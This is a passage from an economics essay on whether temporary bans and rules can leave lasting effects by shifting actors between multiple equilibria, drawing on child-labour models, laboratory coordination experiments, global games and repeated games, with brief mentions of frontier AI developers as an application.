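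To explain this, they used a model with two sectors, only one of which the ban covers. If people can move freely between the two, children leave the covered sector, adults take their places, and total child labour stays the same. If moving is hard, children's wages fall in the covered sector, and families who depend on those wages send more children to work. Child labour can then rise in both sectors.

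The Indian ban failed, but the way it failed gives some support to Basu and Van's first premise. Poor families seem to have responded to lower earnings by supplying more child labour, and this response makes two equilibria possible. A second equilibrium also requires adult wages to rise enough, when children stop working, to keep them out of work. The study can't show whether that would have happened in India, because children did not stop working under the ban.

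Weak enforcement also limits what can be learned from a Brazilian minimum-age law. *Minimum Age Regulation and Child Labor* (Bargain and Boutin, 2019) found no sizeable overall effect in the short run, but hints of a decline in child labor where inspectors were more active.

In 2014 Bolivia went in the other direction and lowered the working age in practice from 14 to as young as 10. *The Impact of Expanding Worker Rights to Informal Workers* (Lakdawala, Martínez Heredia and Vera-Cossio, 2023) found that work among children under 14 fell, especially where employers faced a greater threat of inspection, although it should have risen if looser rules simply led to more child labour.

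This is limited evidence, because Bolivia relaxed one rule but tightened others. The same law gave working children protections similar to those of adults, which could have made them more expensive or troublesome to hire. Children under 14 were also already working before the law, mostly in informal jobs. Testing whether a good equilibrium survives without a ban would require a country where the ban had already taken children out of work and the government then lifted it.

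### Does the sceptic or the reformer have to prove it?

Some economists reject policies based on multiple equilibria because nobody has shown that the equilibria exist. Basu called this a fallacy, because seeing an economy in one equilibrium does not prove that it has no other. There was no hard evidence for a single equilibrium either, so he argued that policy would have to rely on theory and circumstantial evidence for the time being.

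Basu is right that the sceptics have not proved their case. The two countries with the same wages show how little one can learn from the current state of a labour market, and it would be a mistake to rule out a temporary ban just because nobody has seen the second equilibrium. But that doesn't make the two assumptions equally likely. In the growing economy, for example, there were two equilibria only while A was between 18 and 23. Someone who knows that a country's wages depend mostly on world prices has good reason to doubt that it has two equilibria, even without a direct test.

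In the same lecture, Basu said that where poverty causes child labour and nobody can raise adult wages, the government should typically still not ban it. Multiple equilibria were one of the exceptions, and he wanted anyone who relied on them to make the case carefully.

A temporary rule needs less evidence behind it than a permanent one, because families lose less if the government is wrong. Suppose a government cannot tell which of the two countries it is governing, and it bans child labour for three years. Suppose also that growth would end child labour after twelve years anyway. If there is a second equilibrium, each family gains 2.5 a year for those twelve years, or 30 in all. If there isn't, each family loses 2.5 a year for three years, or 7.5 in all. On average the ban raises family income if the chance of a second equilibrium is more than one in five. If the government kept the ban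 for all twelve years in either case, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

One in five is probably too low. A family that needs 8 and falls from 7.5 to 5 may go hungry, and an equal gain for another family does not make up for that. The government could reduce the risk by supporting families during the ban.

It could also watch adult wages. In Basu and Van's simple model, an adult wage that rises above 8 during a complete ban shows that parents can afford to keep their children at home, and a wage that stays near 5 is a reason to lift the ban early. In a real country, wages change for many reasons, and officials don't know exactly how much each family needs. They would also have to be sure that the children had stopped working, because if many were still working, low adult wages would be weak evidence of what a complete ban could achieve.

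## How many actors a rule must move, and for how long

A temporary rule may fail to move an industry to a second equilibrium even where one exists. In the base example, a rule that binds only half of the firms fails because the threshold is 60 per cent. If the rule binds 70 per cent, a safe firm earns 4.2 and a risky one 3.7. The unbound firms then choose to become safe, every firm earns 6, and none wants to go back to risky conduct when the rule ends.

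A rule's success depends on how many firms actually behave safely. If a rule binds 70 per cent of firms but a fifth of them ignore it, it moves only 56 per cent and fails, because the threshold is a little over 60 per cent. A narrower rule can succeed if some firms would be safe whatever the others did. If 20 per cent would be, the rule has to move only a little over 40 per cent more.

### Partial bans in a labour market

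A partial ban binds only some of the actors who could engage in a practice. It is weaker in a labour market than in the base example, because children who lose their jobs can look for work at firms the ban doesn't cover. Basu and Van analysed this by imagining a government that could enforce a ban only on firms with red-headed owners, not green-headed ones.

Suppose there are n identical firms and N families, each family has one adult and m children, and a child does γ times as much work as an adult. When everyone works, each firm uses (1 + mγ)N/n units of labour. If a ban on child labour covers only some firms, they can replace all their children with adults as long as they need no more than N units in total, the amount the adults can supply. This holds when the ban covers at most n/(1 + mγ) firms. The children then move to the other firms, and wages and the amount of child labour do not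 change.

In the first child-labour example, each family has one child, who does half as much work as an adult, so the limit is two thirds of the firms. Say there are 30 firms, each using 5 units of labour. If the government bans child labour at 20 of them, those 20 can hire all 100 adults and the other 10 can hire all 100 children.

A wider ban does change wages, but not necessarily for the better. The firms it covers compete for too few adults, so the adult wage rises. All the children crowd into the few firms that may still hire them, so their wage falls.

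| Firms covered, out of 30 | Adult wage | Child's wage | Family income | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 5 | 2.50 | 7.50 | All work |
| 21 | 5.71 | 1.67 | 7.38 | All work |
| 22 | 6.36 | 0.63 | 6.99 | All work |
| 25 to 30 | 10 | none | 10 | None work |

With 21 or 22 firms covered, every child still works, for less money, and the family is poorer because the child loses more than the parent gains. Basu and Van showed that with other assumptions about production, family income could rise instead. Either way, a ban like this has failed to reduce child labour, and lifting it would simply restore the old wages. (With 23 or 24 firms covered, so few places are left for children that their wage falls to zero.)

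Once the ban covers 25 firms, the adult wage reaches the 8 that a family needs. Parents withdraw their children, adults spread across all 30 firms, and the wage settles at 10. So in this economy the ban has to cover five sixths of the firms, although the tipping threshold is only 60 per cent of the children. A child who loses a job at a covered firm and finds one elsewhere doesn't count towards that 60 per cent.

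The American bill against imports made with child labour would have been a partial ban, because it could not reach firms that produced for their domestic markets. Bangladesh's association of garment manufacturers and exporters expected the bill to pass and took steps to dismiss children from its members' factories. Basu and Van quoted a newspaper commentary reporting that the children went on to much worse work, such as breaking bricks or prostitution. They also worried about adults' jobs. A ban that raises costs could sharply shrink an export industry and leave working families worse off if profit margins are thin and foreign customers can easily buy elsewhere.

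### When capital can leave the country

A ban that covers every firm in a country can still fail if the firms' owners can invest abroad. In his lecture on labour standards, Basu pointed out that after a ban on hazardous work, some capital may move to a country without a ban instead of into safe firms at home. Workers can't follow it as easily, so wages in safe firms rise less than they would if the capital stayed.

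The loss of capital can remove the second equilibrium. Suppose so much capital leaves after a complete ban on child labour that firms pay 3 less at every level of employment. The adult wage without child labour is then 7 instead of 10. A family needs 8, so the children will go back to work when the ban ends. Repeal may bring the capital back, but by then the children are working again.

Basu concluded that similarly placed countries should legislate at the same time, so that capital has less reason to leave any of them. He considered this the main reason for having international labour standards, and thought developing countries should decide what the standards contain. Governments would then face a coordination problem themselves, since each may be willing to ban a practice only if the others do. A rule on frontier AI that bound developers in only some countries could face the same problem.

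### What firms expect when the rule ends

Even a rule that has moved every firm can fail on the day it ends, because each firm must then guess whether enough of the others will stay safe. Perfect compliance under the rule doesn't help much with that guess, because the firms had no choice. Suppose a firm thinks it equally likely that all its rivals will stay safe and that all of them will go back. On average it expects 3 from safe conduct and 3.5 from risky conduct, so it goes back. If the other firms reason the same way, they all go back, as each feared. A known end date can make this worse by giving firms time to prepare for a relapse that each expects the others to join.

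How long a rule lasts matters mainly if the past, and not only expectations, shapes what happens afterwards. In 1991, Paul Krugman, in *History versus Expectations*, and Kiminori Matsuyama, in *Increasing Returns, Industrialization, and Indeterminacy of Equilibrium*, worked out when it does. Both studied economies in which one industry becomes more productive as more people join it. In Krugman's model, workers can change industries, but moving costs more when many people move at once. In Matsuyama's, people choose between farming and manufacturing once, at the start of their working lives. In both models the economy can change only gradually, so the inherited division of workers between industries persists for some time.

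The same idea can be applied to the base example. Suppose that equipment lasts ten years and that a tenth of the firms replace theirs each year, choosing either safe or risky equipment. At the start all of it is risky. The government then requires all new equipment to be safe, so each year of the rule moves another tenth of the firms. Each firm wants the equipment that will pay best on average over the years it plans for. How long the rule has to last depends on how far ahead firms look and what they expect:

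| What firms expect others to choose after the rule ends | Firms that look 5 years ahead | Firms that look 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe equipment | 4 years | 1 year |
| Risky equipment | 10 years | No length is enough |

Suppose firms look ten years ahead and the rule has lasted ten years, so all of them use safe equipment. The first firms to choose after the rule ends expect everyone to pick risky equipment, which would cut the safe share from 0.9 in the first year to 0 in the tenth. The average is 0.45, below the threshold of 0.6, so they choose risky equipment too, as do the firms after them. If firms look only five years ahead, the same expectation gives an average of 0.7, so they choose safe equipment and the industry does not relapse.

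Only farsighted firms can panic, because they care more about where the industry is going than about where it is now. For the same reason, they need the rule for only a year if they are optimistic.

In Krugman's model, history alone decides the outcome if r² is greater than 4βg, where r is the rate at which people discount the future, β is the strength of the gains from joining a larger industry, and g is the speed at which people can move. If r² is smaller than 4βg, the economy could go either way from a range of starting points, depending on what people expect. So a long rule is most reliable in an industry where firms change slowly and don't plan far ahead. Where firms can change course quickly, a few more years of the rule may add little, and the government has to pay more attention to what firms expect.

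### Law as a public signal

Governments can influence those expectations because laws are public, so everyone hears about a new law and knows that everyone else has too. Richard McAdams, a legal scholar, argued in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) that this shared knowledge can change behaviour even without penalties when people want to coordinate. Schelling had earlier described a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. The bystander can't punish anyone, but drivers follow the directions because each expects the others to.

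In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), Basu argued more generally that a law can work only by changing what people, including officials, expect of one another. The law itself is just ink on paper, and the police officers and judges who enforce it also choose what to do. Any behaviour a law can bring about was therefore already possible as an equilibrium, once officials are counted among the players.

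Some laws work only while they are in force. Basu's parking ban works because drivers expect officers to fine them, and officers do so because the law tells them to. After repeal, nobody expects fines. For a temporary rule to have a lasting effect, firms have to expect enough safe conduct from one another even when they expect no enforcement from officials.

Repeal is a public event too, and how a government handles it could matter a good deal. If ministers say they are lifting a rule because it was too burdensome, each firm has reason to expect its rivals to relax. Firms have more reason to expect safe conduct to continue if ministers say that the industry has adopted safe practices and publish figures showing how many firms still follow them. The government could also promise to bring the rule back if the share of firms following safe practices fell below, say, 80 per cent. A firm that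 believed the promise would expect most of its rivals to stay safe, and if enough firms believed it, the government would never have to act. But safe conduct would then depend partly on a standing threat, so the intervention would be only partly temporary.

### Two experiments with temporary incentives

Two groups of economists have tested temporary incentives in the laboratory and reached different conclusions. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) had students in Barcelona and Cleveland play the employees of a firm, in groups of four that stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, every player chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each player's payoff was 200 − 5E + BM, where E was the player's own effort, M was the lowest effort in the group and B was a bonus rate that the experimenters set.

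At the bonus rates in the game, any effort level was an equilibrium if all four players chose it, and everyone did best when all chose 40 hours. But if even one player chose 0, nobody got a bonus. The tipping threshold was in effect 100 per cent of the other players.

For the first ten rounds the bonus rate was 6. A player who went from 0 to 10 hours would gain 10 if the other three all worked at least 10 hours, and would lose 50 if any of them stayed at 0. By round 10 the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of the 58 groups. Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus for most of them. Of the 38 groups that were stuck at 0 and got a higher bonus, 15 had all four players at 40 hours by round 20, and 11 were still at 0. Raising the rate to 8 worked at least as well as raising it to 14, which suggests that the increase mattered mainly as a signal to try again together. Interrupting the game was not enough,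 since the lowest effort did not rise in the groups where the experimenters paused and announced the same rate of 6.

In the closest match to a temporary rule, ten groups had their bonus rate raised from 6 to 14 and then cut back to 6, which restored the original payoffs. Eight of these groups were above 0 just before the cut. In two of the eight, everyone kept working 40 hours to the end, while in the other six at least one player immediately worked fewer hours. Two of those six later recovered and four settled at a lower level, so about half of the improvements lasted.

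The outcome depended mostly on how the remaining players reacted. In the two groups that recovered, the remaining players kept up their effort, and those who had cut back eventually returned. In the four that did not recover, at least one of the remaining players also cut back. This suggests that the first few firms to break with a safe practice after repeal may matter less than what their rivals do next.

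In the published version of the study, Brandts and Cooper (2006) concluded that cutting the incentives had little effect once a group was coordinating at high effort. That fits the groups whose rate fell from 14 to 10, where the average minimum effort rose. It seems too strong for the groups whose rate went back to 6, because their average fell sharply, though it stayed above where it had started.

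Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, used the same kind of game and found less encouraging results. They introduced a temporary flat reward or penalty after groups had settled into the inefficient equilibrium. Some incentives were large and others worth almost nothing, and some applied only to the best outcome while others applied to several. Every kind improved coordination while it was in place, but groups tended to return to the inefficient outcome once it ended.

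The two results are closer than they look. Hamman and colleagues removed their incentives completely, so their result is best compared with Brandts and Cooper's ten groups whose bonus went back to 6, which also lost half of their improvements. Part of the remaining difference may come from the kind of incentive. Brandts and Cooper changed only the bonus rate, so even after the cut players still earned something for each extra hour of the group's minimum effort. Removing a separate reward or penalty may make players feel more strongly that the reason for effort has gone, and expect others to feel the same. This is only a guess, because the experiments could have differed in other ways that mattered.

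The information players received may also have made a difference. Brandts and Cooper showed each player the efforts of all four, whereas players in earlier experiments of this kind had learned only the lowest. In related work, they found that groups were much less likely to escape low effort when players saw only the minimum. Someone who can see that two others are still at 40 hours has a better reason to stay at 40 than someone who knows only that the group did badly. Governments could similarly publish how individual firms behave after a rule ends.

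It is hard to say how well these results carry over to whole industries. Coordination is harder in the game, because one player's low effort hurts the whole group, whereas in the base example two in five of a firm's rivals could go back to risky conduct before it would want to follow. But the groups had only four players, and smaller groups seem to coordinate more easily. Brandts and Cooper cited earlier experiments in which groups of 14 to 16 all ended up with the lowest possible minimum effort, while pairs almost always reached the highest. Players in their own study also weren't told in advance that the bonus would fall, so the study can't show what happens when everyone knows the end date.

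The length of the bad period before an intervention also seems to matter, but not much. When Brandts and Cooper waited twenty rounds instead of ten before raising the bonus, players at first responded just as strongly, but those who moved to high effort gave up sooner if the rest of the group didn't follow.

### Tightening a law gradually

A law can also fail while it is still in force if it requires too large a change at once. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson model a law that limits some harmful behaviour among people who want to behave like those they deal with. The authorities rely partly on reports from people who obey the law. If the limit is far below what most people are doing, many break it and few are left to report them, which makes breaking the law safer. Those who have decided to break it may also behave worse than before,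 because they now try to match other lawbreakers rather than people who obey the law.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose obeying the law costs a firm 1 for every step by which the law is stricter than what other firms do, and the fine for breaking it is 10. Inspectors catch 20 per cent of violators on their own. If all the other firms obey, their reports raise the share caught to 80 per cent. The government now passes a law that demands four steps at once. If nobody else obeys, obeying costs a firm 4 and the expected fine is 2, so every firm breaks the law.

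If the government asks for only one step, obeying costs 1. That is less than the expected fine of 2, so each firm obeys even if it thinks nobody else will. The new standard becomes normal, and the next step again costs only 1. After four rounds the industry has reached the standard that the abrupt law failed to impose. (The abrupt law would have worked too if every firm had expected the others to obey, since the expected fine would then have been 8. The gradual one works without that confidence.)

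This is an argument for making a rule stricter over time rather than extending it to a few more firms each year. In the base example, when 30 per cent of the other firms are safe, a safe firm earns 1.8 and a risky one earns 3.3. The first firms covered by the rule would be at a serious disadvantage until the safe share passed 60 per cent, and they would have strong reason to lobby for repeal before then. If the standard tightens for all firms together, none falls behind the others.

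Gradual tightening requires a practice that comes in degrees. A government can lower a limit on working hours or pollution a little at a time. If conduct is either safe or risky, with nothing in between, as in the base example, the government can't start by requiring a small change.

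## Whether the new outcome holds after the rule ends

Suppose the government has lifted the rule, every firm in the base example is still safe, and the firms expect one another to stay safe. Sooner or later some firm will cut corners anyway, perhaps because it has a new manager or a bad year. By definition, an equilibrium survives one such lapse, but the definition doesn't determine what the other firms will do once ten have lapsed.

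### How many lapses all-safe can absorb

In the base example, a firm prefers to stay safe as long as more than 60 per cent of the others are safe, so the all-safe outcome can survive lapses by just under 40 per cent of them. This margin shrinks as risky firms gain more from their rivals' care. If the risky payoff is 3 + 2.9x, for example, the margin is only 3 per cent. All-safe is still an equilibrium, and a complete ban could still bring the industry to it. But in an industry of 50 firms, if two returned permanently to risky conduct, all the others would have reason to follow.

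Parents in the first child-labour example have a similar margin, because the adult wage stays above what a family needs until 40 of the 100 children go back to work.

### Risk dominance

The all-risky equilibrium also has a margin, and in the base example it is the larger of the two, because more than 60 per cent of firms have to become safe before the rest want to join them. Game theorists compare the two equilibria by asking which is the better choice for a player who is unsure what the others will do, and John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called that equilibrium risk-dominant. For two players with the same payoffs, it is the one where a player loses more by switching alone.

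With only two firms in the base example, x is either 0 or 1. A firm loses 2 by leaving all-safe (it gets 4 instead of 6) and 3 by leaving all-risky (it gets 0 instead of 3). All-risky is therefore risk-dominant, so a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or risky chooses to be risky, even though both firms earn twice as much at all-safe.

Sensible players may settle for the worse outcome even when both can see the better one. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) makes this plausible with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both of you gain if both accept, but van Damme and Carlsson thought many people would hesitate even after talking it over. Harsanyi and Selten ranked a higher payoff above risk dominance when the two conflicted, so their full theory would pick all-safe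 in the base example. Van Damme and Carlsson found this ranking hard to justify for a single player who can't be sure what the others will do.

(With more than two players, theorists have proposed several definitions of the safer bet, and these can disagree. In the base example they all pick all-risky, because both payoffs are straight lines that cross above one half.)

Which equilibrium is risk-dominant depends partly on what a firm would earn by deviating alone, a payoff no firm receives at either equilibrium. If a safe firm earned 2 + 4x instead of 6x, firms would still earn 6 at all-safe and 3 at all-risky, but a firm that was safe alone would earn 2 instead of 0. A firm would then lose only 1 by leaving all-risky, all-safe would be risk-dominant, and the tipping threshold would fall from 60 per cent to a third. A government could change the payoffs this way by promising to compensate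 safe firms when their rivals are risky. It would pay nothing while every firm was safe, but the promise would have to outlast the rule.

### Occasional mistakes over the long run

Two papers examine what happens when people keep making occasional mistakes. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied a population in which more successful conduct spreads, but some players switch at random. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), different people play the game each time. Each knows only part of what earlier players did and usually chooses the best reply to it, but sometimes makes a mistake.

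No outcome is permanent in these models, because enough mistakes will eventually happen together to overturn it. But when mistakes are very rare, people typically spend almost all of the time at one equilibrium. In symmetric games with two players and two choices, this is the risk-dominant one, as Yildiz explains in the MIT lecture slides *Learning*. In the base example, just over 40 per cent of firms have to lapse at about the same time to undo all-safe, while just over 60 per cent have to switch to restore it. The first is far more likely, so when mistakes are very rare, firms spend almost all of the time away from all-safe.

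To see how long this takes, suppose that each year every firm makes the better choice given the share of the industry that was safe the year before, except that one time in ten, independently of other firms, it does the opposite by mistake.

| Firms | Lapses that undo all-safe | Average wait | Switches that restore it | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 39 years | 5 | 5,700 years |
| 21 | 9 | 10,500 years | 13 | 107 million years |
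| 51 | 21 | 175 million years | 31 | A billion billion years |

Seven firms would be safe less than 1 per cent of the time in the long run, but a temporary rule would give them about 39 safe years on average, which may well be worth having. With 51 firms, the long-run result has no practical importance, because the industry would stay at whichever equilibrium the rule had left it in. Rarer mistakes have the same effect. If firms erred one time in a hundred, even seven of them would stay safe for an average of 29,000 years. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Glenn Ellison's observation that switches between equilibria can take "incredibly long".

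These waits are so long only because the mistakes are independent. If a recession every thirty years or so pushed half the firms into cutting corners at once, all-safe would last about thirty years on average, even in a very large industry. An official estimating how long a new norm will last should probably worry less about individual lapses than about events that would tempt many firms at once.

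It also matters whom each firm watches. Suppose the firms are arranged in a ring and each cares only about its two neighbours. If two neighbouring firms lapse in the same year, each has one risky neighbour, so x is 0.5 for both and they stay risky. The firms on either side now have a risky neighbour too, so they follow, and the relapse spreads round the ring. Two such lapses are enough however many firms there are, and a larger ring has more places where a relapse can start. This fits with the idea that switches can be much faster when a population can move through a series of small steps, which *Coalitional stochastic stability* attributes to Ellison and to Suresh Naidu and Samuel Bowles.

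James Bergin and Barton Lipman raised a more basic objection by showing that the long-run result can favour any stable outcome if mistakes are more common in some situations than in others. Suppose the seven firms err one time in ten when the industry is risky but one time in a hundred when it is safe, perhaps because they protect earnings of 6 more carefully than earnings of 3. The all-safe outcome then lasts 29,000 years on average and the all-risky outcome 5,700, so the industry is safe about five sixths of the time. Risk dominance therefore gives a reasonable guess about which outcome is more fragile, but someone who knew why firms make mistakes could make a better guess.

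### Entrants with risky habits

New firms can end all-safe much sooner than mistakes alone would. Suppose two of the 21 firms close each year and are replaced by two from places where risky conduct is normal. If new firms take three years to adapt, six firms, or 29 per cent, are risky out of habit at any time. The other 15 still prefer to be safe, but now only three of them have to make a mistake in the same year to undo all-safe. If each makes a mistake one time in ten, the average wait before all-safe ends falls from 10,500 years to about five.

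If the entrants took five years to adapt, ten of the 21 firms would be risky at any time, and the other 11 would become risky too, even if no firm made a mistake. All-safe lasts in the base example only if the share of firms that enter each year, multiplied by the years they need to adapt, stays below 40 per cent. The rule hides this problem while it is in force, because entrants have to comply from their first day. Before lifting the rule, a government could look at how many firms enter the industry and how quickly they adopt its practices.

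Entrants should matter less in Basu and Van's labour market, where a newly arrived family only has to look at the adult wage.

### When firms are unsure about the payoffs

So far, every firm has known the exact payoffs from safe and risky conduct, and has known that the others know them too. A game in which players have a little private uncertainty about payoffs is called a global game. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson showed that this uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium.

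Suppose the risky payoff is θ + x, where θ is 3 in the base example, but no firm knows θ exactly. Each firm makes its own estimate, slightly too high or too low, and can't see the others'. If every firm knew θ, there would be two equilibria whenever θ was between 0 and 5. Above 5, risky conduct has the higher payoff even if all the other firms are safe, and below 0, safe conduct has the higher payoff even if no other firm is safe.

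If a firm's estimate is just below 5, about half of its rivals probably have higher estimates, and almost all of those will be risky whatever the others do. The firm can therefore expect at most about half of its rivals to be safe. If half are, it earns 3 by being safe and about 5.5 by being risky, so it chooses to be risky. Firms with slightly lower estimates can work this out, so they choose to be risky too. The same reasoning applies to lower and lower estimates until 2.5, where a firm that expects half of its rivals to be safe earns 3 either way. Similar reasoning starts with estimates below 0 and works upwards, so every firm with an estimate below 2.5 chooses to be safe.

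When θ is 3 and the estimates are accurate, nearly every firm therefore ends up risky. A ban can make the firms safe while it lasts, but afterwards they return to the only equilibrium. If θ were 2, they would have been safe without a ban. So in this version of the game there is no second equilibrium for a temporary rule to move firms to, and the rule could have a lasting effect only by changing the payoffs. Very accurate estimates don't change this, because the chain works just as well when they are off by only a hundredth.

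Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, extended the result to large groups, showing that each player acts as if any share of the others, from none to all, were equally likely to make a given choice. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* cites two sets of experiments as strong support for this method of predicting behavior. The method would seriously weaken the case for temporary rules if it always applied, but it depends on fairly specific conditions.

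One is that firms must think it possible, however unlikely, that θ is above 5 or below 0. If everyone knew that it was between 1 and 4, and knew that the others knew, neither chain could start and both equilibria would survive.

The uncertainty also has to be about something the firms share. In another version of the stag hunt, van Damme and Carlsson let each hunter meet a hare by chance, independently of the others, and found that the cooperative equilibrium could survive if these meetings were rare enough. The same is true in the base example. If each firm independently had a 10 per cent chance of having a private reason to be risky, firms without one would expect 90 per cent of their rivals to be safe, and would earn 5.4 by being safe and 3.9 by being risky.

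Most important for a government, private estimates have to matter enough compared with public information. Morris and Shin worked out how much. Let σ be the typical error in a firm's private estimate and τ the typical error in what everybody knows publicly, on a scale where the payoffs here are divided by 5. There is only one equilibrium if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

Suppose private estimates of θ are typically off by 0.5. If the public estimate is 3 and typically off by 1, the left side is about 3.5, which is below 2π, and all but a few firms with unusually low estimates choose to be risky. If the public estimate is typically off by only 0.25, the left side is over 1,300 and both equilibria are possible again.

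A rule might supply such information. After several years in which every firm has been safe, the industry may have good public figures on what safe conduct costs and earns, and publishing them could preserve the second equilibrium. The figures would be less informative about what risky conduct would earn, since nobody has tried it for years. Markets can also provide some of this information. *Common belief foundations of global games* lists, as one objection to global games, that people in coordination problems usually generate public information as they go, especially through prices.

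About half of the improvements in Brandts and Cooper's experiment survived when the bonus went back to its old rate. This may be partly because the players all knew the payoffs. Low effort was by far the safer choice, but when payoffs are known to everyone, the theory of global games does not rule out high effort.

Firms could also try to reassure one another by talking. Morris and Shin describe a result by Sandeep Baliga and Stephen Morris on when this works. Two players can honestly share what they know if a player who refuses to cooperate gains nothing from the other's cooperation. A player who would gain will say whatever encourages the other to cooperate, whether or not it plans to cooperate itself. In the base example, a risky firm does earn more when its rivals are careful. Pledges to stay safe after the rule ends are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because a firm that planned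 to be risky would also want to make one.

### Restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Firms also interact repeatedly and can respond to what their rivals did before. This can create a second equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, a firm gets 6 if all are safe, 3 if all are risky, and 7 if it alone is risky. Suppose each firm follows a policy called a grim trigger, in which it stays safe until it learns that another has been risky, and is then risky for good.

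Let δ be the discount factor, the value a firm places on a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. Let L be the number of periods before the others detect a breach and respond. A firm that breaks ranks earns 7 for L periods and 3 in every later period. Staying safe is at least as good if

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 7(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + 3δ^L/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ^L ≥ 1/4. If δ is 0.9, L can be at most 13, since 0.9^13 is about 0.254 and 0.9^14 about 0.229. With a longer delay, the firm has enjoyed the 7 for so long that it no longer minds what comes afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar limit on detection lags between AI developers when the risk of disaster is moderate.

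All-risky remains an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rivals to be risky forever gains nothing by being careful. The firms therefore face something like a stag hunt, where each chooses between the trigger policy and being risky forever. With two firms, the trigger policy is the safer bet only if δ^L is greater than 4/7 (a firm that is careful alone still gets 0).

| Discount factor (δ) | Longest lag at which restraint can hold | Longest lag at which it is also the safer bet |
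|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 periods | 2 periods |
| 0.9 | 13 periods | 5 periods |
| 0.95 | 27 periods | 10 periods |
| 0.99 | 137 periods | 55 periods |

With δ = 0.9 and a detection lag of ten periods, two firms that trusted each other could maintain their restraint, but if each thought the other equally likely to follow either policy, both would choose the risky one. Faster detection helps because it makes abandoning restraint less profitable and shortens the time a careful firm is exploited.

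The resulting norm is self-enforcing because each firm expects its rivals to notice a lapse and respond. In the base example, by contrast, a firm stays safe even if no rival would ever notice a lapse. In the single-round version of this game, the government had to keep a penalty in place permanently. Here the other firms impose the penalty by withdrawing their own care, which cuts the offender's earnings from 6 to 3. This private enforcement has to last as long as the legal penalty would have.

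Under a grim trigger, the firms that punish lose as much as the offender, so they may be tempted to forgive, and an offender who expects forgiveness has little to fear. One accidental lapse would also end the restraint for good. Firms could instead respond to a breach by being risky for a fixed time and then going back to safety. With δ = 0.9, one period of punishment is enough to deter a breach if firms detect it after one period, and three are enough if detection takes five. A mistake would then lead to a few bad periods.

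Restraint can outlast the rule only if firms know what their rivals are doing, and they may have relied on the rule for that information. Suppose government inspectors publish each firm's record every quarter, and without them rivals would take four years to learn of a breach. If δ is 0.9 per quarter, restraint can hold with a lag of one quarter but not with a lag of sixteen. A government that lifted the rule and dismissed the inspectors together would therefore remove the second equilibrium too. If it dropped the fines but kept the inspectors and their reports, firms could punish breaches themselves.

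## Habits, learning, investment and values: other reasons conduct can outlast a rule

A temporary rule can also have lasting effects by changing the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the example, where a safe firm earns 6x and a risky one 3 + 4x, a complete ban had no lasting effect. But suppose that during the ban firms find a cheaper way to be safe, which adds 1.5 to the safe payoff. When the government lifts the ban, a safe firm earns 7.5 and a risky one 7, so every firm stays safe.

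The cheaper method made all-safe an equilibrium, which it had not been before the ban, so this ban did not move firms between two equilibria of the same game. In the new game, a firm's best choice still depends on what its rivals do, and the tipping threshold is 75 per cent. If the method saved firms more than 3, safe conduct would be best even for a firm whose rivals were all risky. If it saved them less than 1, all firms would return to risky conduct.

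A rule can change the game in at least four ways. Firms may learn that the safe option is better than they had thought. They may make a sunk (unrecoverable) investment in it, as in the model of the airline that moved its hub to Frankfurt. Their values may change, so that managers or customers come to think the old practice is wrong. Or the rule may create institutions and interest groups that outlive it, such as compliance departments and companies that sell safety equipment. Habit works much like investment, since practice makes the new conduct easier, but nobody has to pay for it. Some of these effects last longer than others. For example, what firms learn stays useful as long as it is true, whereas equipment wears out.

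One can distinguish a change in the game from a move between equilibria by asking what a firm would do if its rivals returned to the old practice. In the base example, the firm would return too if more than 40 per cent of them did. A firm that had found a safe method that was cheaper whatever its rivals did would keep using it, even alone. Researchers can seldom observe this choice directly, but they can sometimes study a rule that binds only a few actors and leaves everyone else's conduct unchanged. If those few keep up the new conduct after the rule ends, a change in what others do can't be the main reason.

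### Hirschman's acquired morality

The economist Albert Hirschman suggested to Basu in February 1995 that a temporary ban could have a lasting effect by changing people's values. As Basu and Van report his argument, what people consider moral depends a good deal on what they are used to. Some societies regard hitting children as a natural or even desirable punishment, while others find it abominable. Attitudes to child labour may also depend on familiarity, with people tolerating it where it is common and being horrified by it where it is rare. If so, a temporary ban could get people used to children not working, and after repeal they would refuse to send their own children to work whatever the family's income. Basu and Van called this an acquired morality.

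An acquired morality against child labor would make the effects of a ban much more robust than in Basu and Van's own model. Suppose a recession after repeal cuts the adult wage from 10 to 6, when a family needs 8. In their model the children go back to work, but with an acquired morality they stay at home. They would stay at home even in the small trading country that never had a second equilibrium. Families there would then live on 5 instead of 7.5, so this is not obviously a good outcome. It is also hard to say whether such a ban makes parents better off, because it changes the preferences by which they judge the result.

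Basu and Van found the argument eminently plausible, and noted that it also leads to multiple equilibria, through social norms. Whether it does seems to depend on whether people's moral views follow what their neighbours do. If people disapprove of whatever is rare around them, widespread child labour and its absence can both be stable, and a ban moves people from one to the other. If someone who grew up under the ban stays averse to child labour even when all her neighbours send their children to work, the ban has changed her payoffs for good. After a ban, the two cases would look the same until enough families sent their children back to work.

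### Learning from a strike on the London Underground

The cleanest evidence for the learning route comes from a two-day restriction. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike, comparing those whose journeys it disrupted with the rest.

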